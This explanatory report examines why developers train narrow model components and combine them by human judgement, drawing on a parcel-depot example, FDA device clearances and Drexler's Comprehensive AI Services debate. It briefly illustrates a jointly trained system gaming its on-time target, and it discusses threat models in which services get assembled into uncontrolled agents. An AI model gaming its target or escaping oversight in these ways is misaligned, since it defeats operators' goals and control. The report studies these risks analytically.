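# Why machine-learning developers give models narrow objectives and combine them by human judgement, and whether they will continue

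## What separate objectives and human integration mean

Most AI products are systems of several parts, and the model a product is known for is only one of them. For example, the model GPT-5 is part of ChatGPT, a system that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as several models of different sizes joined to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Someone or something has to integrate such a system, which means deciding what parts it contains, how they connect and how much each part's output counts.

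Engineers have traditionally trained each learned part of a system separately on its own limited task, then fitted the finished parts together by hand. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described this as the usual way to build a machine that reads documents. One part found the relevant field on the page, another cut it into characters, a recogniser scored each character, and a last part picked the most plausible reading. The paper proposed training the whole chain together instead, using the errors in its final answer, and reported a commercial bank-cheque reader that used the idea.

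Developers can also train the parts together or, more recently, let a model organise them, instead of giving the parts separate objectives and combining them by human judgement. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, asked whether developers should write a system's control logic in ordinary code or let an AI model drive it.

### Objectives, parameters and error signals

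A model is a computer program that takes an input and returns a prediction, a classification or some new content. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number, and these numbers make up most of the network's parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network, rather than writing them by hand.

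Training needs an objective, meaning a quantity to push down or up. In the simplest case it is a loss: a measure of the gap between the output the network produced and the correct one, averaged over many examples. For every parameter, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The collection of these slopes is the gradient, and it serves as the error signal. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

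new parameter = old parameter − (step size × slope of the loss)

Back-propagation is the standard way to compute the slopes. It goes layer by layer from the output back to the input, and it works only if every operation responds smoothly to small changes.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where no correct answer is available for comparison. The training program rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, adjusting the parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text, typically to predict the next word or piece of a word. After further training, it can carry out many tasks from written instructions.

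### One depot, built three ways

A parcel depot with two vans might use two models. One, the address reader, turns a photograph of each parcel's label into text. The other, the time predictor, takes the address and predicts how many minutes each van would need to reach it. An engineer's rule then puts the parcel on the van with the shorter predicted time.

This is a pipeline, a chain of separately trained parts, each of which passes its output to the next. The engineers train the address reader on photographs and clerks' transcriptions of the addresses in them, and its objective is to get the characters right. They train the time predictor on old delivery records, and its objective is to keep its predicted minutes close to the actual ones. Neither objective measures late parcels. The interfaces between the parts are a line of text and a pair of numbers, which anyone in the depot can read.

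The engineers use their judgement in writing the rule, and they need more of it as the depot grows. Suppose they add a model that predicts the chance that nobody will be at home when the van calls. To weigh minutes against chances, they score each van as its predicted minutes plus 30 times that chance, and send the van with the lower score. The 30 is a combination weight (unrelated to the weights inside a network), and it reflects the engineers' opinion that a failed delivery is as bad as half an hour's delay. Engineers usually tune such numbers by hand after they have assembled the system, a step that LeCun and colleagues called "extremely tedious, time consuming, and almost certainly suboptimal".

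Real logistics systems are built in much the same way. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, Ye et al. (2026) forecast how far a delivery will deviate from its expected time under each way of fulfilling an order, and an optimiser uses the forecasts to choose one. An optimiser is more complex than the depot's rule, but people still specify what it should minimise and which limits it must stay within.

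Now suppose the depot's owners care only about late parcels and want to train for that directly. A small example shows why this could give a different result. One parcel must arrive within 55 minutes. The north van would take 50 minutes and the south van 60. One time predictor outputs 20 minutes for the north van and 90 for the south, while a second outputs 56 and 54. The second is far more accurate, with a mean squared error of 36 against 900, but using it would put the parcel on the south van, which would arrive five minutes late. Using the first would put the parcel on the north van, which would arrive on time.

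Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, make the same point with a knapsack that has room for one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. They distinguish the prediction loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the truth, from the task loss, which measures how bad the resulting decision is. Their main example of a task loss is regret:

regret = f(x\*(ĉ), c) − f(x\*(c), c)

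In the depot example, c stands for the true travel times, ĉ for the predicted ones, x\* for the van that the rule picks from a given set of times, and f for the number of minutes the parcel actually takes. The accurate predictor has a regret of 60 − 50 = 10 minutes, and the wild one has a regret of zero. A perfect predictor would also have zero regret, but no real predictor is perfect, so a more accurate predictor can have higher regret than a less accurate one. Liu (2026), in a tutorial also titled *Decision-Focused Learning*, repeats the warning that better predictions do not in general lead to better decisions.

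End-to-end training adjusts all the learned parts together according to the quality of the final output, here the lateness of parcels. The error signal has to pass back through the choice of van to the time predictor, and from there to the address reader, but the choice of van blocks it. If the accurate predictor's figure for the north van drops from 56 to 55.9, the same van leaves and the parcel is just as late, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the predictor. Below 54, the choice switches abruptly. Mandi and colleagues survey methods that replace such a switch with a smooth substitute. The depot might treat the choice during training as 45% north and 55% south, shares that shift slightly whenever a prediction shifts. A single line of address text also blocks the signal, so the address reader would have to pass on several candidate addresses with scores, much as LeCun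 and colleagues had their recogniser pass on a graph of alternative readings.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the smoothness problem, since the depot could reward every parcel that arrives on time. But *Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with real parcel collection, notes that fully end-to-end learning often suffers from sparse, late rewards.

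Joint training needs no correct answers for the individual parts, so the depot no longer needs clerks to type out addresses. However, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) shows that joint training can need exponentially more examples of the whole task in some situations. Joint training also makes it less certain what the outputs passed between parts mean. People still design the modules of such a system, as *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out, but nothing forces a module to learn the role its designer intended. The jointly trained depot could well end up with the predictor that outputs 20 and 90. The depot would choose the right vans using those figures, but a clerk who read them to a customer as arrival times would be badly wrong.

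The depot can also give the assembly to a language model. The model receives data on the day's parcels, a written instruction to get them out on time, and descriptions of the address reader and the time predictor. The order of steps is not fixed in advance. With a clean label, the model might call the address reader, then the time predictor, then choose a van. With a smudged label, it might get two possible addresses from the address reader, get times for both, and choose the van that passes both streets. A model that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other models and assembles the results is called an orchestrator. Developers can instruct a general language model to do this or train a model for the purpose.

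*HuggingGPT* (2023) is an early example. It used ChatGPT to plan the steps of a user's request, to select specialist models from their written descriptions on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and to summarise their results. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes this kind of system, an agent, from a workflow, in which language models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

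*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. When the engineer's rule picks a bad van, the depot can find the line of code and the person who wrote it, but there is no such line behind an orchestrator's choice. The paper also describes delegation in today's multi-agent systems as hard-coded and highly constrained, so orchestrators in the full sense remain less common.

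### Two questions that vary independently

The three depots differ in two respects that are easy to confuse. They differ in the breadth of each model's objective, meaning how many tasks its training target covers, and in integration, meaning who or what joins the parts.

An objective's breadth is the range of tasks it covers. Getting the characters of an address right is a narrow objective. Getting parcels delivered on time is broader, since it covers everything the depot does. Predicting the next word in text of every kind is broader still, because doing it well draws on skill at a great many tasks, even though its formula is as simple as the address reader's.

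*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) lists the decisions that integration requires: which component handles a given input, what context that component receives, and how the system combines intermediate results. People can make these decisions in advance, training can determine them, or a model can make them while the system runs.

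| Who or what integrates | Narrow components | Broad models |
|---|---|---|
| People | Address reader and time predictor, joined by the engineer's rule | One language model called three times, with three sets of instructions, in an order the engineers fixed |
| Training | The same two models, with a training run that sets the numbers in the van rule from records of late parcels | Several language-model calls, with an optimiser that rewrites their instructions until fewer parcels arrive late |
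| Another model | The same two models, called by an orchestrator in an order it chooses | An orchestrator that hands whole districts to other language models |

The table's columns show the two ends of the scale of breadth, and the depot trained end to end on late deliveries falls between them. Systems of every kind in the table can be built. *HuggingGPT*, for example, put a language model in charge of specialist models. Systems in the middle row can include parts that back-propagation cannot pass through, such as a hand-written rule or a search engine, and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) surveys methods for tuning such systems. Zaharia and colleagues describe one of these methods, DSPy. A developer lays out the steps and chooses a measure of success, and the software tunes the instructions and examples for each step to raise that measure. *Optimas* (2025) tunes the settings of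 separate components towards a single reward on the final output, and it allows the connections between components to change from one input to the next.

A broad model under human integration can look just like the old pipeline from outside. Anthropic's guide recommends having one instance of a model answer users while another only screens their messages for inappropriate requests. The screening instance has a narrow job but not a narrow objective, since its training covered far more than screening, and a new paragraph of instructions could set it to sorting invoices. The depot's address reader, by contrast, has its one task built into its parameters, so to change the task the engineers would have to collect new examples and train it again.

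### Persisting, changing form, ending

In the practice this report examines, developers train components separately on limited targets, and people decide how to combine them. The practice persists in a field if developers there keep building new systems this way. Old systems that nobody has got round to replacing are weak evidence that it persists.

The practice changes form when one feature survives without the other, or when each survives in part. The depot's system would have changed form if its engineers had replaced both models with a general language model given narrow instructions, but kept control of the sequence of steps. It would also have changed form if they had kept the address reader and time predictor but let an orchestrator take over from the engineer's rule. Hybrid systems, which are trained jointly, wholly or in part, but keep human-defined interfaces or separate checks,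 belong in this category too. Given Glasmachers's point about roles, an interface counts as human-defined only if something makes the part produce the intended output, such as an address that a clerk could read and correct. Labelling the part "address reader" on a diagram is not enough.

The practice ends when developers no longer set separate targets for the parts and people no longer decide how the parts connect. Instead, they state the final goal and accept or reject the result. The practice would have ended at a depot where a single general model looks at the label and names the van, because there would be no separate parts to integrate.

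In every version of the depot, people decide that it should exist, that late parcels are bad and how much to spend on the problem. These choices do not count as integration, because if they did, the practice could never end and there would be no point in asking whether it will continue. One leftover rule against overloading a van would make an otherwise jointly trained depot a hybrid, but it would not show that the practice persists.

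The hardest case to classify is a depot whose finished code looks traditional, with an address reader, a time predictor and a rule, but was designed entirely by an AI system. The model did the integrating before the depot opened. Such a system has to be classified by who made the decisions, whatever the finished code looks like. An engineer who reads the design and changes the 30 to a 45 still does part of the integration, while one who looks only at the monthly count of late parcels has left it to the AI system.

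## Why engineers split the work, and what splitting costs

The depot's engineers trained an address reader and a time predictor, and neither objective measured late parcels. Engineers accept that drawback because separate parts are easier to specify, repair and check than one system trained on the final result, and sometimes need far fewer training examples. Splitting has other drawbacks, some of which appear only after a system has been running for a while.

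### What engineers gain from separate parts

A limited task is easier to specify and measure. The address reader gets each character right or wrong, and a clerk can check its work in seconds. Running deliveries well is harder to define and measure. The depot would have to decide how to count a parcel that arrives on time but soaked, and any monthly figure would reflect traffic, weather and absent drivers as well as the software.

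Splitting the work also makes faults easier to locate. If a parcel for Mill Road ends up in Hill Road, the engineers can check the line of text that the address reader passed on. If it reads "Hill Road", the error came from the address reader, and if it reads "Mill Road", it came from a later step. A single network that assigns a parcel to a van directly from a photograph produces no such line to check.

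Engineers can test, replace and reuse a separate part. If the depot buys slower electric vans, only the time predictor needs new training. The returns desk can use the address reader unchanged. Engineers can also add simple safeguards around a part they do not fully trust. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, recommends treating every model as an unreliable function. It uses Geoff Hulten's example of a smart toaster whose model picks the toasting time. More training makes the model burn toast less often but cannot rule out a fire, so the designers cap the time in ordinary code or fit a thermal fuse that cuts the power. They can test the fuse without knowing anything about the model.

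Teams can work in parallel once they have agreed on an interface. One team can rebuild the address reader while another improves the time predictor, as long as the address remains a line of text in the same format. The teams still need to coordinate. According to the same chapter, key difficulties of such systems arise at the interfaces between learned and ordinary components.

Finally, cheap models can filter the work for expensive ones. Suppose the depot handles 10,000 labels a day. A small model costs 1 unit per label, and a large one that can read terrible handwriting costs 100. Running the large model on everything costs 1,000,000 units. If the small model reads every label first and passes on only the 500 with low confidence scores, the total falls to 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000 units. But the large model never sees a label that the small one has misread with high confidence. Social media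 companies similarly filter posts before ranking them, and the objectives of those stages can conflict.

### Clearance by stated use

In medicine, regulation also favours limited tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated intended use, such as flagging suspected appendicitis on a scan. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A narrow claim makes it easier to find an equivalent device and to design a test.

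About 97% of AI devices have come through this route, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy. It counts 1,614 entries in the FDA's update of 4 September 2026. Of the 181 decided between January and June 2026, 135 were in radiology. The FDA compiles the list largely by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms and warns that it is not comprehensive.

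Some in the industry want fewer reviews. A petition of October 2025 sought a partial exemption from 510(k) for several types of radiology software, including software that detects possible disease and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. The FDA refused in a letter of 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The refusal may not be final, since the agency's device news page, *CDRH New* (2026), lists another official notice on exempting such software, dated 16 September.

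Meanwhile, the models behind the clearances have become broader. The company Aidoc already had a cleared product that looks for one condition, a tear in the wall of the aorta. On 7 January 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared an Aidoc product that flags 11 findings on CT scans of the body, from appendicitis to pelvic fracture. Aidoc built both products by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large network that developers train once and then adapt to particular jobs.

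Aidoc still supplied separate evidence for each finding. It tested each of the 11 on 280 scans, and each had to reach an area under the curve above 0.95, which measures how well the software's scores separate scans that show the finding from scans that do not. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The lowest result was 0.974, for small bowel obstruction. The product raises a separate flag for each finding, and doctors must still read every scan in full. Another submission, which the FDA dates to 27 January, covers four more findings, including a collapsed lung and a broken or dislocated shoulder.

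Aidoc combines the 11 findings and three that the FDA had cleared earlier into a single workflow, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears AI triage tool that can detect 14 acute conditions*. Another company has also adapted a foundation model in this way. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that the FDA cleared its chest X-ray software in September to find lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities.

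Device regulation therefore protects narrow claims but no longer requires a narrow model behind each one. The narrow claims may not last either. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. In it, the agency raises the possibility of a "competency assessment" loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. If the FDA adopts something like this, developers might be able to submit a general model without testing it on a fixed list of findings.

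### How splitting can reduce the testing needed

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua gave a mathematical argument for splitting the work in systems that must almost never fail. They made it in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, and their company, Mobileye, applied it to driving.

Suppose engineers will accept a failure rate of at most ε. To tell whether a complete system fails at rate ε or 2ε, a tester has to see some failures. Even at rate 2ε, the first failure takes 1/(2ε) examples on average, so the test needs on the order of 1/ε examples, or roughly a billion if ε is one in a billion. Training such a system would probably take several orders of magnitude more examples.

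Now suppose that the engineers split off the part of a car's software that prevents collisions with other vehicles. One module detects vehicles anywhere in the camera image, and another reacts to those in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. For this part to fail, a vehicle must be in a dangerous position and the detector must miss it:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position)

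Collecting enough misses of dangerous vehicles to measure their rate would take too long, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle in general. Dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easier to detect, and unusual vehicles appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead. With this assumption, engineers can use the detector's overall miss rate in the formula, and they can measure that rate on every vehicle in every image.

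The saving grows when several parts must all fail before the system does, as when a radar backs up the camera. For T parts with failure probabilities p₁ to p_T, the bound is:

P(all fail) ≤ c^T × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

The parts need not be fully independent, but failures elsewhere can make a part at most c times as likely to fail. If each of three parts fails about once in a million cases and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 in 10¹⁸. By the paper's formula, engineers could establish the one-in-a-million rate for all three parts, with 95% confidence, from about 16 million examples without a failure. Testing the combination directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

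This is an enormous saving, but it depends on c. If a single cause, such as a power cut, disables all three parts whenever it disables one, they fail together once in a million cases, about a trillion times as often as the bound allows. Engineers cannot easily measure c, because they would need cases in which two parts failed together, and those occur only about once in 10¹². They have to use what they know about the sensors to argue that the parts fail independently. The bound also assumes that failures that happen while every part is working, such as a burst tyre, are rare enough to ignore. If the engineers divided the task badly, such failures might be common.

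### When the final label hides its parts

Splitting can also help with training when the final answer contains almost no usable information about any one of the judgements behind it.

The standard example is parity. Suppose a final label records only whether the number of yeses among three yes/no judgements is odd or even. Changing any one judgement changes the label, so knowing two of the three does not help predict it. If a yes counts as −1 and a no as +1, the label is the product of the three numbers.

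A barely trained network's guess on each judgement might have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, which means the guess is right 55% of the time. Over n examples, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n, so a real correlation of ρ begins to stand out when n reaches about 1/ρ². If people have labelled each judgement, detecting the correlation for each guess therefore takes about 1/0.1² = 100 examples. If they have labelled only the parity, the training program can compare only the product of the three guesses with the label. When the guesses err independently, that product has a correlation of 0.1³ = 0.001 with the label, and detecting it takes about a million examples.

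Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tried something similar with real networks in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Each example consisted of k small images, each showing one straight line that sloped up or down, and the network had to give the parity of the slopes. One part scored each image, and a second part combined the scores. The researchers trained this design once on the parity alone and once with additional labels for the slope of each line.

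With the additional labels, training reached a good solution within 2,500 steps, whatever the number of images. With the parity alone, it worked for one or two images but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed the failure to a weak training signal rather than to the network's size or a dead end in the search for good parameters. For an idealised version of the task, they proved that the part of the gradient that depends on the right answer shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows. For the actual experiment, they estimated that random noise could mask this part entirely once there were three or more images.

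The additional labels also have a limit, because the second part of the network still has to learn parity from the scores. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that a simple network made no progress on random parities of around 30 inputs. A programmer who knows the rule could write it in one line of code, which is a reason to have people combine the parts as well as to train them on separate objectives.

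In most real tasks, unlike in parity, each judgement has some effect on the outcome by itself. If the final label were the majority of the three judgements, a guess with a correlation of 0.1 to its own judgement would have a correlation of 0.05 to the label. Engineers could detect that with about 400 examples, compared with a million for parity. The depot is closer to the majority case, since reading more addresses correctly should usually reduce lateness even if the time predictor is mediocre.

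Pretraining, or training a network on a large body of general data before its particular task, weakens the argument further. If a pretrained network already gets each judgement right 75% of the time, each guess has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and the product of the guesses has a correlation of 0.125 with the parity. The network then needs only about 64 examples to learn even the parity. The million-example figure applies to a network that starts with almost no relevant skill, and few developers now start with such a network if a suitable foundation model exists.

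Intermediate labels also cost money. Aidoc needed three senior radiologists to settle the correct answers for the 1,769 scans in its test, and it needed labelled scans for training too. The depot, by contrast, learns for free whether a parcel was late. If final outcomes are a thousand times cheaper than intermediate labels, a developer can use a hundred times as many and still spend less on data. Glasmachers names huge training sets and the computing power to process them as key prerequisites for the successes of deep learning. The case for splitting is therefore strongest where final outcomes are scarce and failures must be extremely rare, which is much more true of car crashes than of late parcels.

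### Errors, interfaces and local targets

A chain of parts gives the right result only if every part works. If three parts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of the time. With ten such parts, the figure falls to about 60%. Independence matters less here than it does for the camera and radar. The chain would be right 85% of the time if the three parts never failed on the same parcel, and 95% if they always failed on the same parcels. Extra sensors help because all of them must fail to cause an accident, whereas one failure is enough to make a chain fail.

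The 95% may itself be too high, because the engineers trained the time predictor on delivery records with correct addresses. In use, it receives whatever the address reader produces, including streets that do not exist. A later part can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, for instance by checking the street against the postcode, but only if someone has built it to do so.

Interfaces also discard information. Suppose the address reader assigns a smudged label a 51% chance of being Mill Road and a 49% chance of being Hill Road, but passes on only "Mill Road". The rule picks the north van, which gets to Mill Road five minutes sooner than the south van but does not serve Hill Road. A sensible clerk who knew about the 49% would have chosen the south van, which serves both. The rule can't take that uncertainty into account because it receives the same text whether the reader's figure is 51% or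 99%.

Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. If the text depends only on the photograph, then:

I(street; text) ≤ I(street; photograph)

Here I(A; B) is the amount of information B carries about A. Later parts that receive only the text cannot recover what it left out, however good they are. Engineers can widen the interface, as LeCun and colleagues did with their graph. *From Models to Systems* describes a transcription service whose screen designers might want confidence scores and alternative wordings from the speech model. But a wider interface is harder for people to check and makes the parts more dependent on each other, so engineers lose some of the benefits of splitting the work.

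Even when nothing is lost between parts, a part's own target can diverge from the final goal. With the more accurate time predictor, the depot chose the slower van. *From Models to Systems* describes a real case at the travel site Booking.com, where more accurate predictions of customers' preferences did not necessarily raise hotel sales and sometimes reduced them. The team thought this might be because customers found very accurate suggestions creepy. The company adopted more accurate models only if they improved the whole system. This is sensible, but it means engineers have to test the whole system each time they improve a part, which is some of the work that splitting was supposed to save.

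### Separately trained parts still depend on each other

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) argues that giving a part its own objective and training data does not make it safe to change. Its slogan is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned part adapts to its training inputs, so changing any one of them can alter the best use of all the others.

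Sculley and colleagues give the example of a correction built on top of another model. Suppose the depot's time predictor always underestimates the south van's time by ten minutes. Retraining it would take weeks, so an engineer adds ten minutes to the van's figure in the rule. A year later, another team trains a better predictor without the bias. The rule still adds the ten minutes, so the south van now looks slower than it is and more parcels arrive late, even though the new predictor is better on every test its team ran. They warned that a stack of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any single model makes the system worse.

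Combining models by vote creates a similar dependence. Suppose the depot has three address readers and takes the majority answer. Each misreads 10% of labels, but no two misread the same label, so the majority is always right. The engineers then replace one with a new reader that misreads only 5%, all of them labels that one of the remaining readers also misreads. The vote now fails on those 5%, even though the new reader makes half as many mistakes as the one it replaced.

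The team also described undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, the depot's customer service desk might have started quoting the predicted minutes to callers, and might have kept doing so after joint training made them useless as arrival times. An interface keeps parts separate only if the engineers know who relies on it and how those users interpret the numbers. Training the parts separately does not provide this knowledge, but the engineers can record these uses and test for them.

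### Why one overall target can also mislead

Even if developers drop the local targets because splitting has so many drawbacks, and train everything on the final result, they still have to express that result as a number. That number is rarely quite what people want.

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the depot counts a parcel as on time if the driver reaches the door before the deadline. For years this figure tracks good service well. Then the owners train the whole system to raise it. Stops at empty houses are quicker because nobody has to sign, so the system learns to send vans when people are out. The on-time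 figure rises but more parcels go undelivered, even though no part has malfunctioned and the training has done exactly what the owners specified.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies how employers should pay people who do several tasks. In their model, an employer can measure some tasks better than others, and effort on one task makes effort on another harder. A bonus for the easily measured task then draws effort away from the rest. They discussed how teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

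For example, a driver might have ten hours to divide between speed and care, where the value of the work is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. An even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus for speed leads the driver to spend nine hours on speed and one on care, the value falls to 9, and with no care it falls to zero. The employer would do better to pay a flat wage, provided that the driver takes some care without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume people often do.

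The comparison with machine learning is imperfect, because a network does not get tired or bored. In one respect, though, the network is worse. A driver on a flat wage may still handle parcels gently out of habit or decency, but a network trained only on punctuality gets no error signal about broken parcels, so training will adjust its parameters only to increase punctuality.

Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. At the depot, this would mean training a model as hard as possible on travel times, while a person or a separate check looks after breakages and drivers' hours. This argument for splitting still holds when data is plentiful and models are pretrained, because it depends on what people can measure and not on how many examples they have.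 Splitting does not make the local targets safe, since Goodhart's law applies to travel times too, and the person who weighs minutes against breakages may weigh them badly. The argument would also be much weaker if the depot learned to measure breakages as reliably as travel times, because the owners could then include both in a single target.

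## Forecasts that the practice would last, and the objections

Engineers have good reasons to split work among separate models, but those reasons could weaken as AI improves. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued in detail that the split would last. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, forecast that even AI far beyond human ability would consist of many systems with limited tasks. He called this forecast Comprehensive AI Services.

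He was arguing against a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that can do nearly any intellectual task, pursues its own goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable.

### What Drexler forecast

Drexler defined services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client can be a person or another program. At the depot, the address reader serves the time predictor. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), specifies that a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

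A limited task can still call for very broad knowledge. Drexler's main example was translation, a task that ends once the text has been translated. A translation system would do better with some knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering, and training for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at the translation. Drexler's services could therefore use much broader knowledge than the depot's address reader, whose knowledge is limited to characters.

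Drexler expected AI development itself to become a set of such services. It already consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and none of these requires skill at everything. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate the parts of AI development that people still do, and so all of AI development. When Drexler wrote, programs had already found better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.

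Progress could then lead to further progress without any system modifying itself. One service might find a better training method, which another would use to build a better system for designing chips. The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that build new ones when a client wants something no existing service provides.

Drexler thought a single general agent unnecessary because clients want particular results, such as a proved theorem or a designed spacecraft, and no single result requires every skill. A general agent would need the same skills as a set of specialised systems, and the same means of acquiring new ones, but its developers would also have to pack everything into one autonomous system. He considered that harder to build and no more useful. He also thought it misleading to start with an imaginary all-purpose system and ask how to divide it, because developers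 build complex systems by combining parts. A talking self-driving car, for example, combines parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpretation. He still wrote that people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it, because so many want to.

Drexler's forecast is firmer about limited tasks lasting than about people continuing to combine them. He expected people to move from implementing systems to describing tasks and judging performance, and he counted coordinating other services as a service too. At a depot run this way, the address reader and time predictor might remain, with their narrow objectives, but an AI service rather than a person would write the rule connecting them.

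### His claims about safety

Drexler said his model was both a description of AI development and a prescription for it. He favoured separate parts because developers can test each one, limit the information it receives and set independent systems to criticise each other's proposals. He also argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task removes whatever doesn't serve that task, so components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A finished service also need not keep learning, since its developers can release each version as a fixed program. Shah thought this point did not address the systems people usually worry about, which learn or plan while they are running.

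Drexler also suggested that highly capable security services could arrive before AGI agents and keep them in check. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked how there would be time to prepare, since anyone with access to the services could immediately use them to assemble an agent. Shah's best answer was that current training methods produce systems with short time horizons, so an agent with very long-term plans might require a further breakthrough. Wei Dai was not convinced, and Shah agreed that the arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept Drexler's position.

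Drexler himself listed other dangers, including malicious users, addictive applications and combinations of services that start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought it fortunate that the safer way to build AI was also the natural one. But either claim could be true without the other. Developers might go on building systems from limited parts and still produce something dangerous, or systems built that way might be safer but lose out to a single model that works better. Most of the objections concern the second possibility.

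### Whether learned structure beats designed structure

Shah doubted that a collection of services could compete once a general agent was possible. He thought deep learning had shown that "if you can do something end-to-end", it will work better than a structured approach. He wrote that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He accepted that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power.

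Drexler's reply, in the report, was that end-to-end training is a powerful way to make a component but has a bounded scope, and that developers would still get broad ability by combining well-focused parts. A depot could train one network to go from photograph to van and still need other systems for invoices and complaints. The disagreement is therefore about how much a single training run can cover. When the report came out in January 2019, most of the examples on both sides were systems for one kind of task.

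OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month later. Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, after GPT-4, and acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one language model could provide many. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that a general system would be more complex to build, and that general agents looked easier to develop than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable, and he noted that developers were fitting general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. He expected the best systems to use several models even for work involving only language.

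That forecast is weaker than the original. A general model with a narrow job, like the message screener in Anthropic's guide, does not have a narrow objective. In 2023 Drexler still defended the division of labour, but his argument no longer depended on separately trained specialists.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected to human-designed structure, though not to modules as such. He argued that modules will be "very uncompetitive" with structure found by training if people must specify what each one does and how it connects to the others, or even just understand it. In his view, people are not clever enough to know what the best internal structures are. He added that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too, and the idea would offer no reassurance about safety.

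Some tasks may also be hard to divide among services. Ngo gave the example of writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the prose. Even when tasks can be divided, separate services may be inefficient, because people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also need the same faculties, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could learn new tasks without retraining.

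Ngo also argued that the system combining the services would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, so that it could assign the right parts to an unfamiliar task. That would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services as well. In that case they disagree only about how well the divided version would perform, which neither could measure in 2019. Ngo did accept an important part of the forecast, that services would be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

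*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, gave the historical case for preferring learned structure. It was published two months after Drexler's report and did not discuss services. Sutton described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on search and learning and improves as computing gets cheaper.

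In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, when programs combined it with self-play, from which they learned to judge positions. In computer vision, researchers replaced their hand-designed detectors of edges and other features with neural networks that have very few built-in assumptions about images.

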